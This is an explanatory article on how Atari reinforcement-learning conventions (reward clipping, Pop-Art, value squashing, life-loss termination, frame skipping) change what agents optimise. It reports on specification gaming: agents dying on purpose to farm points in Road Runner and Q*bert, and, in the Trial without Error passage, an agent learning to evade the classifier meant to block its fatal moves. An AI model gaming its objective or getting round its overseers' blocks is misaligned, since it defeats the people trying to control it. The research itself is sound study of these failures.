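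In a second experiment, the agent's network estimated ten values, using clipped and unclipped rewards with five discount factors each. Before every episode, a selection routine picked whichever of the ten seemed likely to earn the most real points. After the researchers balanced the sizes of the ten errors, this agent did much better than the version with a single value. Schaul and colleagues attribute a good part of the gain to the option of pursuing clipped rewards whenever that raised the real score. This suggests that clipping is more than a necessary evil, since the agent appears to have benefited from it even when it could use unclipped rewards.

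To see where the two objectives diverge, they plotted each training episode's score against the number of rewards in it. In some games, as expected, the agent trained on clipped rewards collected more rewards and the other agent scored more points. In Alien, however, the policy trained on clipped rewards could score more points as well. The same happened in Ms. Pac-Man, where van Hasselt and colleagues had found the opposite with a different agent.

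An agent trained on clipped rewards can reach a higher game score than one trained on the score itself if the clipped rewards are easier to learn from. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* notes that clipping makes rewards effectively denser because it gives them all the same weight. If one event is worth 5,000 points and the others 10, the large one dominates the errors and the network learns little from the rest. After clipping, each 10-point event counts as much as the 5,000-point one, and the 10-point events happen much more often.

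Clipping changes nothing in games that award one point at a time, such as Pong, Freeway (one point per road crossing), and Ice Hockey (one point per goal).

The benefit of clipping may also depend on the learning algorithm. *DNA* (2022) presents a version of PPO that uses two separate networks. It normalizes rewards instead of clipping them, because of a concern that clipping would bias the agent towards something other than the real score. Normalization rescales rewards to a standard size while keeping their proportions. The paper reports no advantage in clipping over normalization for either DNA or ordinary PPO, but acknowledges that deep Q-learning, the family DQN belongs to, might need clipping because its returns vary so much.

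## Learning from unclipped scores

Without reward clipping, the agent learns from the game's own points, but the size of its updates varies widely from game to game. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured this with Double DQN on 57 games. For each game, they took the median length of the gradient, which determines how far each update moves the network's weights. Without clipping, the medians for 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, a range too wide for any single learning rate to suit.

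Even with clipping, the medians spanned almost four orders of magnitude, because clipping evens out the size of rewards but not their frequency. A value is a sum of many rewards, so an agent that scores every second has much larger values to learn than one that scores every minute.

The structure of the network widens the range of update sizes further. If every point in a game counted double, the weights in the network's last layer would have to double to predict the new values, and the errors would double too. The update to an earlier layer depends on the product of those weights and errors, so it would quadruple, even though that layer only has to detect the same things on the screen as before.

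### Pop-Art

To learn from real points without this problem, van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It keeps a running mean μ of the learning targets and a running mean ν of their squares. When a new target Y arrives, both move towards it by a small fraction β:

μ_new = (1 − β)μ + βY

ν_new = (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ_new = √(ν_new − μ_new²)

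The network then learns to predict the normalized target (Y − μ)/σ, which is usually close to zero whatever the game's scale. To get a value in points, the agent multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ. If h is the output of the second-to-last layer, and w and b are the weights and offset of the last one,

value = σ(w·h + b) + μ

Changing μ and σ would change the value of every state at once, including values that were already right. So before learning from the new target, Pop-Art corrects the last layer:

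w_new = (σ / σ_new) w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

Substituting these into the formula for the value gives exactly the old value for every input.

For example, let μ = 10, σ = 5 and β = 0.1, and suppose the network outputs 2 for some state, which represents a value of 20 points. A target of 100 for a different state then raises μ to 19 and σ to about 27.4. The correction lowers the first state's output to about 0.04, which keeps its value at 20 instead of letting it jump to about 74. The new target is 2.95 after normalization.

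A large target raises σ before the network learns from it, so the normalized target always lies within √((1 − β)/β) of zero, however large the original target is. The limit is 3 in this example and about 100 with β = 0.0001.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the correction on a small network that learned to output the value of a binary number. Every thousandth example was 65,535, and the rest were below 1,024. Plain gradient descent needed a low learning rate to stay stable on the large examples and barely improved between them. Normalizing without correcting the last layer allowed faster learning, but each large example disrupted the predictions for small numbers. The full method learned quickly without disrupting those predictions.

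Pop-Art does not change the training objective because it normalizes only the values the network is trained to output. The agent still computes its target as r + γ max Q(s′, a′) in points, and a terminal state is still worth zero. Since σ is positive and all actions share the same μ and σ, the action with the highest normalized output also has the highest value in points. Subtracting a mean from each reward would instead act like the survival bonus discussed earlier, with the opposite sign, and could make the agent prefer shorter or longer episodes.

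In the Atari experiment, Pop-Art reduced the spread of gradient sizes to less than two orders of magnitude, with median sizes between roughly 1 and 20 for 95% of games.

### The 57-game experiment

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN with Pop-Art for 200 million frames on each game, clipping neither rewards nor errors. They then ran the best-performing agent in each game for 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. They compared the results with scores that an earlier paper had published for Double DQN with clipping.

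The Pop-Art agent did at least as well on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in human-normalized score was +0.4% and the mean difference was +34%. Although these overall differences are small, scores in individual games changed a lot.

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
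| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,683 | 3,470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −9,022 | −13,585 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |

The published scores reproduce the median difference but not the mean. In Video Pinball, the human tester beat random play by only 1,411 points, so the Pop-Art agent's shortfall is nearly 18,000 percentage points. That alone would lower the 57-game mean by about 315 percentage points, and no gain in another game is nearly large enough to make up for it. The reported mean difference of +34% is therefore poor evidence that Pop-Art is better.

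Pop-Art also changes how the network learns, so the two agents differ in more than their objectives. This can affect scores even in Ice Hockey, where clipping does not change the rewards. The Pop-Art agent averaged −4.1 there, 12 percentage points below the clipped agent's −2.7 on the human-normalized scale. Differences of this size in other games are therefore weak evidence about the effect of clipping.

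The Bowling result is more informative. The Pop-Art agent averaged 102 points, and the most a player can score without strikes or spares is 90, so the agent must have been getting some. This supports the claim that clipping had discouraged them, though it doesn't rule out that Pop-Art just made the agent a better learner.

### Ghosts and motherships

In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. With unclipped scores and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a 1,600-point ghost that takes 27 seconds to catch is still worth more than a 25-point pellet the agent can eat immediately. Clipping reduces both rewards to 1, so a ghost even one decision step away is worth slightly less than that pellet.

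Time Pilot is a shooting game in which destroying a mothership takes the player to the next level. The Pop-Art agent learned to do this quickly, earning many points. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. It scored higher despite this seemingly worse play, with 8,339 points to the Pop-Art agent's 4,870.

Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor, which makes both agents optimize only for rewards in the next dozen seconds or so. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the agent can shoot one ordinary target a second, for 100 points each, and will survive two minutes on the current level. If it shoots the mothership instead of the first target, it gets 1,000 points but moves to a harder level, where it dies after 20 seconds in all.

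| What the agent adds up | Stay on the level | Shoot the mothership |
|---|---|---|
| Game score | 12,000 | 2,900 |
| Real points, γ = 0.99 | 715 | 1,580 |
| Clipped rewards, γ = 0.99 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Real points, γ = 0.999 | 5,600 | 2,640 |

In Time Pilot, clipping happens to cancel the effect of discounting, because it removes the bonus that would lead a short-sighted agent to leave the safer level. An agent trained on unclipped scores would need a longer horizon to choose to stay there. Training the Pop-Art agent with a higher discount factor would test whether this explains its lower score.

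### Squashing values instead of rewards

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, also wanted agents to learn from real points, but they shrank large values with a fixed function:

h(z) = sgn(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01

This turns 25 into about 4.3 and 1,600 into about 55. A value 64 times as large becomes only about 13 times as large, but it is still larger. The network learns these squashed values, and its target is

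h(r + γ max h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

The agent first converts the next state's value back into points, using the inverse function h⁻¹. It then discounts that value, adds the real reward and squashes the sum with h. The small term εz in h limits how much the inverse can magnify errors, so an error of 0.1 in the network's output can never become more than 10 points.

Squashing the value is much safer than squashing each reward. Without discounting, ten rewards of 10 and one reward of 100 both have a value of 100, which h turns into about 10. Applying h to each reward instead would make the ten small rewards worth about 24 in total, while the large one would still be worth about 10. The agent would then prefer frequent small rewards, much as it does with clipping.

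Pohlen and colleagues prove that their method preserves the best policy in deterministic games, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Let Q* be the optimal action values. If the network has learned h(Q*), inverting h gives Q*, the ordinary Bellman update leaves Q* unchanged, and applying h gives h(Q*) again. The squashed values therefore satisfy the new update rule, and because h is strictly increasing, they rank actions in the same order as Q*.

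The proof fails in random games because the network learns the average of the squashed outcomes, which generally differs from the squashed value of the average outcome. Suppose one action ends the game with 100 points for certain, and another ends it with either 0 or 250 points, each with probability one half. The second action is worth 125 points on average, but the agent chooses the first because h(100) is about 10.05, while the average of h(0) and h(250) is about 8.67, the same as for a certain 78 points. With losses, the agent would rather take an even chance of losing 250 points or nothing than accept a certain loss of 100.

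For games with randomness, Pohlen and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, learning settles on a single set of values, but not that those values lead to the best policy. Multiplying all values by a positive constant would preserve the best policy even in these games, but it would leave the relative sizes of a game's rewards unchanged.

The original ALE was deterministic, so the proof covers it if the agent can see the console's full state. Sticky actions add randomness. Even without them, four images don't show everything in the console's memory, so two situations that look identical can turn out differently. But the distortion is often small. If the agent in the example expected another 10,000 points whichever action it chose, it would correctly take the gamble, because h is nearly a straight line over a short range of large values.

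The resulting agent beat an average human player on 40 of 42 games, using the same settings for every game. It also used a discount factor of 0.999, an extra loss term to keep learning stable at that discount factor, and demonstrations from an expert player, so its performance can't be attributed to value rescaling alone.

### One agent for every game

Differences in scale matter even more when one network has to learn many games at once. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on all 57 games without giving its policy the game's identity. They started from IMPALA, in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, and added a version of Pop-Art that kept a separate mean and scale for each game.

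| Agent | Median score, clipped | Median score, unclipped |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

The scores are human-normalized. When clipping was removed and nothing replaced it, ordinary IMPALA learned nothing on at least half of the games. With Pop-Art, the agent performed about as well when trained on real rewards as on clipped ones. A network with separate value outputs for each game but no normalization did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA, so Pop-Art's gain didn't come from the extra outputs.

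Pop-Art nearly doubled the median score even when rewards were clipped. Under clipping, games with frequent rewards still produce larger updates than games with rare ones, and they can dominate training. During unclipped training, the running mean passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling.

When one policy is shared across games, normalization can change which policy is best. Dividing by σ leaves the ranking of policies within each game unchanged, but a shared policy may have to give up skill in one game to gain it in another, and a separate σ for each game changes how much each game counts in that tradeoff. An agent that maximized total points would favour the games with the biggest scores. Pop-Art gives each game a similar influence, which is closer to what a median of human-normalized scores measures.

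### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues later proposed a simpler method that doesn't touch the network's weights. Return-based scaling divides each temporal-difference error by

σ = √(Var(R) + Var(γ) · E[G²])

where Var is the variance, R the reward on a single step and G the discounted return. The discount factor has a variance because the formula counts it as zero on the last step of an episode. In a long episode of T steps, with γ close to 1, that variance is about 1/T. The second term thus allows for the large error that can occur when an episode ends and all the expected future reward disappears.

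The formula estimates how large errors are likely to be early in training. Schaul and colleagues considered dividing by the measured errors instead, but these shrink as the agent improves, so dividing by them would magnify the remaining noise. Return-based scaling changes how far the network moves in response to an error but preserves the objective, because correct values still have an average error of zero.

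Return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to overall performance when the agent used a single value estimate per game. The unclipped agent was already learning well without it, which seems to contradict the earlier evidence that removing clipping alone fails. Schaul and colleagues attribute most of the agent's success to Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. When they tried plain gradient descent in a similar agent, scores stayed close to random play at every learning rate they tested.

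Adam can adjust for the scale of a single game, but it can't balance several sources of error that share the same weights, because the largest source dominates the gradient. This explains why return-based scaling made such a difference to the agent with ten value estimates. It probably also helps explain IMPALA's collapse, since its optimizer works similarly.

In the experiment described earlier, clipping achieved a higher mean score than Pop-Art, value rescaling and return-based scaling. So preserving the objective didn't produce the best overall result, although the comparison can't separate clipping's effect on the objective from its effect on how easily the agent learns.

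Pop-Art did badly in Asterix, where the score resets at a million. Each reset changed Pop-Art's scale abruptly, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Return-based scaling stayed stable because it averages over all the data the agent has seen. Pop-Art's collapses may have been partly due to a cap of 1,000 that Schaul and colleagues put on its scale, which removes the guaranteed limit on the normalized target. Without the cap, their settings would have limited the target to a magnitude of about 32, but with it, a target of −1,000,000 normalizes to about −1,000.

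Skiing needed a different remedy because its large penalties on every step make all values strongly negative, while a new network's estimates start near zero. Schaul and colleagues found that the average estimate could take 500 million frames to become accurate, more than twice as long as van Hasselt and colleagues' whole experiment. Starting the estimates at the average return instead made the agent learn faster, and it passed human level in under 2 billion frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57, a DeepMind agent from 2020.

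### From R2D2 to the agents of 2026

By 2019, a leading Atari agent could learn without reward clipping. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski et al., 2019) presented R2D2, a descendant of DQN with a memory of earlier observations, which exceeded human level in 52 of the 57 games. According to online notes by Sherwin Chen, R2D2 rescales values with an invertible function, as Pohlen and colleagues' agent does. Its usual discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 15 seconds away counts about half as much as an immediate one. With DQN's discount factor, a reward's weight falls by half in less than 5 seconds.

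DreamerV3, published in 2023, learns a model of its environment and uses one algorithm for more than 150 tasks. It relies partly on normalization to handle the differences between them.

Some recent agents still clip rewards. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that receives unclipped rewards from the wrapper but stores only their signs for training, which has the same effect as DQN's clipping. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) also clips its training rewards.

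Chen and colleagues tested their agent on Atari-100K, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 decision steps per game (less than two hours of play).

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 104.5% | 179.9% |
| BBF (2023) | 91.7% | 224.7% |
| DreamerV3 | 46.6% | 112.0% |

These agents differ in too many ways for the scores to show whether clipping helped. Still, an agent that learns only from the signs of rewards had the highest median human-normalized score of the twelve methods compared.

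The benchmark also suits clipping. Because agents have so little play to learn from, frequent rewards of equal size are useful, and telling large rewards from small ones may matter less than finding any reward. Its 26 games exclude Bowling and Skiing, where clipping badly distorts the objective.

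## Treating the loss of a life as the end of an episode

Even when an agent learns from a game's real points, its training objective can differ from the raw game score, because the wrapper also controls where the sum of points stops. In most Atari games, the player has several lives (five in Montezuma's Revenge, for example) and keeps scoring until the last one is gone. Under life-loss termination, the sum used for training stops each time the agent loses a life.

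### Restarting the game or only flagging the loss

The simpler of the two ways to end an episode when a life is lost is to restart the whole game. A Breakout example on CoCalc, a website for running and sharing code, does this after every lost life, so the agent never plays with its other four lives.

The more common wrapper leaves the game running and changes only what the learner receives. The version in OpenRL (2023), a reinforcement learning library, does the same job as the one in Stable-Baselines3. If the number of lives falls during a decision step but stays above zero, the wrapper marks that step as the end of an episode. It also tracks bonus lives, so losing one of those ends an episode too. After a lost life, the next episode starts with the single do-nothing input described earlier, and the code discards any reward from that step, so the learner may never receive points that arrive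 just after a death.

According to a comment in the OpenRL code, the game continues after a lost life so that every state stays reachable. If each lost life restarted the game, the agent would see later levels only when it reached them on its first life.

The names do little to distinguish the two versions. Gymnasium, a standard interface between agents and games, has a "terminal on life loss" option that marks a step as terminated whenever the player loses a life. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same phrase for ending the episode with a reset, and calls the flag without a reset "life information".

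Both versions give the same learning target at the moment of death, but they differ in where the next life begins. A full reset returns the agent to the game's opening, while the flag alone lets play continue from where the last life left off. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, object that using the flag alone makes the process non-Markovian, because the starting positions depend on the agent's policy. In Breakout, for example, an agent that breaks many bricks on one life starts the next with few left.

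This is less serious for DQN than it sounds. The learning target for a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so every position still has a well-defined best way to play out the life. But the starting positions affect what the agent practises, and they make average points per life a poor way to compare two imperfect agents.

### What a life is worth

On a step that loses a life, a learner that ends episodes only at game over uses the ordinary target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). With life-loss termination the target is just r. To see what this removes, suppose the agent next loses a life on decision step n. The value of its present state, counted to the end of the game, is

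V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿrₙ + γⁿ⁺¹V(sₙ₊₁)]

The last term is the value of all the remaining lives, and life-loss termination sets it to zero. The agent therefore plays every life as if it were the last, and a bonus life has no value to the agent beyond the points that came with it. The two targets agree only on the actual last life.

Pohlen and colleagues describe the result as a risk-averse agent. For example, suppose 100 points are left on a level and rewards are not discounted. A player who loses a life now will still collect 90 of those points with later lives. The player can choose between a safe move, which earns an extra 5 points and keeps the life, and a risky move, which earns an extra 20 points but loses the life half the time. A player who keeps the current life will collect 40 of the 100 points with it and the rest with later lives.

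| Where the sum stops | Safe move | Risky move |
|---|---|---|
| Game over | 5 + 100 = 105 | 20 + ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 115 |
| Next lost life | 5 + 40 = 45 | 20 + ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 40 |

The risky move is better for the game score but worse for the training objective. It gains 15 points immediately but has a one-in-two chance of losing a life. That life is worth 10 points in the game, the difference between 100 and 90, but it counts as 40 in the training objective.

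Ending the episode when a life is lost does no harm if every life starts afresh from the same position and the number of lives is fixed. The total score is then the number of lives times the average score per life, so the policy that earns the most per life also earns the most per game. The learner misjudges the effect of losing a life when something carries over from one life to the next, when the player can earn new lives, or when dying moves the player somewhere useful. All of these happen in Atari games.

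Discounting is another reason to use the convention, because it makes an agent undervalue its lives. Suppose an agent scores 1 point a second, a life lasts about a minute, and the player returns two seconds after a death. At γ = 0.99, the play ahead is worth about 7.1 points. Without life-loss termination, dying merely delays that play by two seconds, reducing its value to about 5.3. (The game will also end sooner, but that is too far off to matter.) The agent would therefore give up a fresh life, and the 60 points it could have earned with it, for two extra points now. With life-loss termination, the agent would lose the whole 7.1 by dying, so it keeps the life.

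A somewhat higher discount factor doesn't fix this. At the 0.997 that Clark and colleagues use, the play ahead is worth about 23, and without life-loss termination, dying still reduces that value by only about 2. The convention may therefore help partly by making up for a short horizon, as clipping seems to do in Time Pilot.

### When only losses lie ahead

A value of zero is a punishment only if the agent expects to gain something by staying alive. Suppose an agent will lose one point every second for the next 30 seconds if it stays alive. Without discounting, staying alive is worth −30 and dying at once is worth 0. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) states that, in general, an agent with negative rewards will try to end the episode as quickly as possible.

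A real game over also prevents further losses, so an agent maximizing the raw game score can benefit from ending the game quickly. But it has to lose every life to do so, and may miss later gains. When losing a life ends the episode, one death is enough to exclude all later losses from the return the agent optimizes.

This probably matters in few games. Roderick and colleagues point out that nearly all Atari games give positive rewards. Their exception is Pong, which has no lives to lose. Trouble is more likely in Pitfall!, where the player loses points by running into logs or falling down holes. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reports average Pitfall! scores for three agents in two settings each, and all six are below zero. When losing a life ends the episode, an agent whose rewards have been mostly negative has some reason to lose lives on purpose, although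 standing in a safe spot would serve it equally well.

### Faster learning in Breakout and Seaquest

Roderick and colleagues rebuilt DQN from the published description and the original code. They found that the 2015 paper had said little about life-loss termination, which they call essential for matching the paper's scores. To show the effect of this rule, they trained agents with and without it on Breakout and on Seaquest, a submarine game with longer episodes and many more moving objects. They trained the agents for 50 million decision steps and tested them every 250,000.

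In Breakout, the agent with life-loss termination improved much faster than the one without it. The agent without it reached similar scores about halfway through training, but its scores varied much more from test to test. In Seaquest, the agent with life-loss termination scored clearly higher throughout.

The word "essential" fits the Seaquest result better than the Breakout one, where the advantage was mainly in speed and stability. Two games are also a small sample for an algorithm as erratic as DQN. According to the same paper, a Breakout agent that averages over 400 points can drop to about 200 after more training.

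A comparison by Roderick and colleagues in the same paper suggests why the convention helps. They compared the action values of a good and a bad network, both from late in training, on the same two Breakout scenes. In one scene, the agent still had time to reach the ball whatever it did next. The actions had almost equal values, and the two networks chose different ones. In the other scene, only a move to the left would save the ball, and the values were much further apart. Small errors in the estimates can change the agent's choice only when the values are close, and setting the value of a lost life to zero widens the gap when a wrong move would lose a life.

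The comment in the OpenRL wrapper gives a similar reason, that ending episodes at a lost life "helps value estimation". A terminal target contains no bootstrapped estimate, so it is correct from the start of training. Breakout has five lives, so the learner gets five such targets per game instead of one.

Later experiments show that the effect depends on the algorithm and the game. In *Dopamine*, which introduced a library of DQN-style agents, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) trained agents with episodes ending either at a lost life or at game over, and averaged five runs of each. They found that ending episodes at a lost life raised scores in some of the simpler games, and they report that the choice can make a dramatic difference to the results, though less so for DQN than for its more advanced descendants. If so, the setting can change the gap between two algorithms, and a new method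 may look better against DQN than it would have under the other rule.

Castro returned to the question in 2025 with DQN alone, again with five runs per setting, and found that the option could have a large impact on its scores. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier remark about DQN unless the effect varies considerably between games. Such variation would be expected, because losing a life reduces the score more in some games than in others.

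### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple and rarely earns points. Just to leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, avoid a creature, fetch a key and return to open a door. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* addresses such games by adding a reward bonus whenever the agent sees an unfamiliar screen. The underlying agent was A3C, in which many copies play in parallel and improve a shared policy.

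The paper reports anecdotally that life-loss termination helped in some games but hurt performance in this one. After 200 million frames with sticky actions, the agent averaged 142.5 points with life-loss termination and 1,127 without it. Its best scores were 500 with termination and 3,600 without.

An eightfold difference is hard to dismiss, but the reporting is careless. For the game without sticky actions, the paper gives the same average, 273.7, both with and without life-loss termination, which looks like a copying error. Its main table also lists 142.5 under a setting that the text describes as having no life-loss termination. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the experiment needs to be repeated to check the numbers.

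The paper's explanation is that losing a life is very different from starting a new episode in Montezuma's Revenge and most other games. A player who dies in Montezuma's Revenge continues in the same room. If losing a life ends the episode, any new rooms the agent finds on its next life add nothing to the value of its earlier actions, so a dangerous jump that opens the way to them appears only harmful. Castro and colleagues object more generally that the agent cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life.

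Without a penalty for losing lives, agents can become too willing to lose them. *First return, then explore* (2020) presents Go-Explore, a method that stores promising situations and returns to them before exploring further. The version that trains a policy to return to them learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to get back to a room's entrance more quickly. This would have been sensible if not for a bug in the ALE's version of the game, which stops a player on the last life from moving on to the next level. The agent often reached the treasure room at the end of a level with no lives to spare and got stuck. The researchers fixed this by ending the episode at the first death, but only for this version of Go-Explore.

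So in the same game, one team gained by removing life-loss termination and another by adding it. These results are compatible because an agent that has barely left the first room needs to take risks, while one that regularly finishes the level needs to have a life left when it does.

### Games that reward dying

Learning agents have found ways to benefit from losing a life in at least two games. This counts against Roderick and colleagues' defense of life-loss termination, which is that it is difficult to imagine a situation in which the best policy would be to lose a life.

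In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and scores by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that learning agents are known to discover. An agent that dies at the right moment on the first level gets to repeat part of it, and it scores more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

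They found this exploit while testing whether a human overseer could keep an agent from ever dying on the first level. A person watched the agent for 4.5 hours and blocked fatal moves, and then a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote, where the classifier failed to recognize the danger. Its death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight, about one death every 200 frames. The points for dying evidently kept the agent searching for a way around the block.

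Life-loss termination should remove the exploit, because the agent repeats part of the first level only after dying, when rewards no longer count. Saunders and colleagues list life-loss termination among the settings for their Space Invaders agent but not for their Road Runner agent, which is consistent with this explanation, though they didn't test it.

Whether the raw game score favours dying in Road Runner is less certain. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* lists it among the games with a "score exploit", meaning that simple exploration finds a way to maximize the score without pursuing the game's stated goal. Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum that a human player would never be stuck in, which implies that a better policy exists. Both could be right, depending on the agent's skill. An agent that would soon die on the second level loses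 few points by dying on the first, but an agent that had mastered the second level might lose many. Comparing the exploit's score with that of an expert who plays on would show whether dying scores higher.

Q*bert is a clearer example. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while enemies give chase. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on it with an evolution strategy, a method that uses neither learning targets nor discounting. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, scored each on one episode, and moved the network towards the 50 best. Chrabaszcz and colleagues deliberately let episodes continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives, and they didn't clip the rewards.

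One agent learned such a strategy. After collecting some points, it stopped progressing through the level. Instead it waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn a new one, and it repeated this over and over.

Each cycle adds points and loses no lives on balance, so repeating it raises the raw game score for as long as the episode lasts. Life-loss termination removes most of this incentive. The jump then earns at most the points for the enemy and forfeits everything else the agent could have earned on that life, while the new life is worth nothing. If the wrapper also clips rewards, killing the enemy counts for no more than any other scoring event.

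The loop shows that losing a life isn't always a setback, but it may not be the best way to play. Chrabaszcz and colleagues give no separate score for it. Their three main runs averaged about 5,100, 16,700 and 263,000 points. The last figure appears to come from a different exploit, a bug that makes the platforms blink and sometimes yields close to a million points. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* reports averages between 15,000 and 19,200 for ordinary A3C agents.

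Ending the episode when a life is lost discourages such tricks, which may please people who want agents to play as the designers intended. But the published result is the raw game score, and the convention can keep an agent from learning a strategy that would raise it.

### Whether the learner should know about lives

The strongest practical argument for ending an episode when a life is lost is that agents learn faster in games like Breakout and Seaquest. Roderick and colleagues add that it seems reasonable to give the agent the extra information that losing a life is bad, since many people know this the first time they play. The human tester whose scores are the usual baseline for human-normalized results presumably knew it too.

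They also acknowledge that relying on such a strong signal makes it harder to apply the method to problems that lack one, such as robotics or open-ended games. Even in the ALE, they had to modify the interface to get the number of lives, because their version provided only the screen, the reward and the end of the game.

Although the score also reaches the agent through code written for each game, the agent has to be given the score and the end of the game because they define the task. The number of lives is a fact about how to do well at the task, which a general learner is supposed to work out for itself.

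*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* shows how much an end-of-episode signal can reveal about how to score well. Its agents had no access to the game's score and learned only by seeking out surprising events. The researchers noticed that an artificial reward of 1 for every step alive, and 0 on death, is enough to get a high score in some games, including Breakout, where staying alive and breaking bricks are nearly the same thing. They therefore removed the signal, so the resulting agent treats death as an ordinary event, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

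Only some researchers have accepted this objection. Machado and colleagues recommend against using life information, and Castro and colleagues followed that advice in their default settings, but other libraries still end episodes when a life is lost. Pohlen and colleagues avoided it for a practical reason: they trained partly on recordings of an expert who kept playing after losing lives.

Clark and colleagues take the strictest position. Their agent, an extension of DQN that trains on a desktop computer, normally learns without life information. They trained it again with that information, in three runs, on games from a small set chosen to predict results on the full collection. They conclude from the difference in results that scores obtained with life information are "invalid for comparison". That is fair if they mean comparison with scores obtained without it. Two agents that both use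 life information can still be compared with each other, though their ranking may not hold for agents that don't.

The complaints about unfair knowledge and a changed objective call for different remedies. To avoid changing the objective, a researcher could give the network the number of lives as an extra input and leave the learning target alone. The agent would have the same game-specific knowledge, but it would have to learn from the points what a life is worth, and in Q*bert it could still discover that a life is sometimes worth nothing. Comparing that agent with one trained under life-loss termination would show how much of the faster learning comes from knowing about lives and how much comes from setting the value of everything after a lost life to zero.

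## Frame skipping

With a frame skip of k, each action the agent chooses lasts for k frames. Unlike clipping and life-loss termination, this restriction also applies during evaluation. Frame skipping therefore affects the published score both by limiting what the agent can do and by changing how far ahead it learns to look.

### Settings that resemble it

Several other settings also involve groups of frames or repeated actions.

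| Setting | What it does |
|---|---|
| Frame skipping | Holds each chosen action for a fixed number of frames |
| Frame pooling | Merges two neighbouring frames into one image |
| Frame stacking | Gives the network the last few images together |
| Sticky actions | On each frame, may repeat the previous action in place of the agent's new one |

Some published papers confuse frame skipping with sticky actions. *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (2018) describes its "frame skip" as a 0.25 probability that the game repeats the previous action, which is what "sticky actions" means. It also states that Mnih and colleagues used the same parameter, but their DQN used a fixed frame skip of 4.

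Frame skipping and sticky actions can be used together, and a longer skip weakens the effect of sticky actions. With a skip of 1, a new action has a 25% chance of not taking effect within its decision step. With a skip of 4, it would have to fail on four frames in a row, which has a probability of 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%.

OpenAI's Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, offered a version of frame skipping in which each action lasted a random number of frames. Machado and colleagues point out that this also makes the discounting random, because the same stretch of play can take more or fewer decision steps.

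### The policies that skipping removes

With 18 actions, four frames of play allow 18⁴ = 104,976 different input sequences. A frame skip of 4 leaves only 18 of them, because the chosen action repeats for all four frames. The agent can no longer tap a direction for a single frame, or reverse halfway through a decision step when an enemy appears.

An agent that acts on every frame can imitate one with a skip of 4 by choosing each action four times in a row. Raising the skip from 1 to 4 therefore cannot improve the best achievable score, and may well lower it. Skips of 3 and 4 cannot be ranked this way, because each lets the agent change its action on some frames where the other does not.

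Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, measure what a task stands to lose by its "price of inertia":

Δ = max [Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, aa)]

Here Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and then playing perfectly, and Q\*(s, aa) is the value of taking it twice first. The maximum runs over all states and actions, so Δ is the most that one needless repetition can cost. They prove that a skip of k lowers the best achievable value by at most

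Δ × (1 − γᵏ⁻¹) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵏ))

where γ is the discount factor per frame. If γ amounts to 0.99 over four frames, the limit for a skip of 4 is about 299Δ. That is roughly three extra repetitions per decision, times the 100 decisions' worth of weight in the discounted sum. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues construct a task that reaches the limit, but they expect ordinary tasks to stay well below it. In most games, few moments are so delicate that holding the joystick a frame too long does the greatest possible damage.

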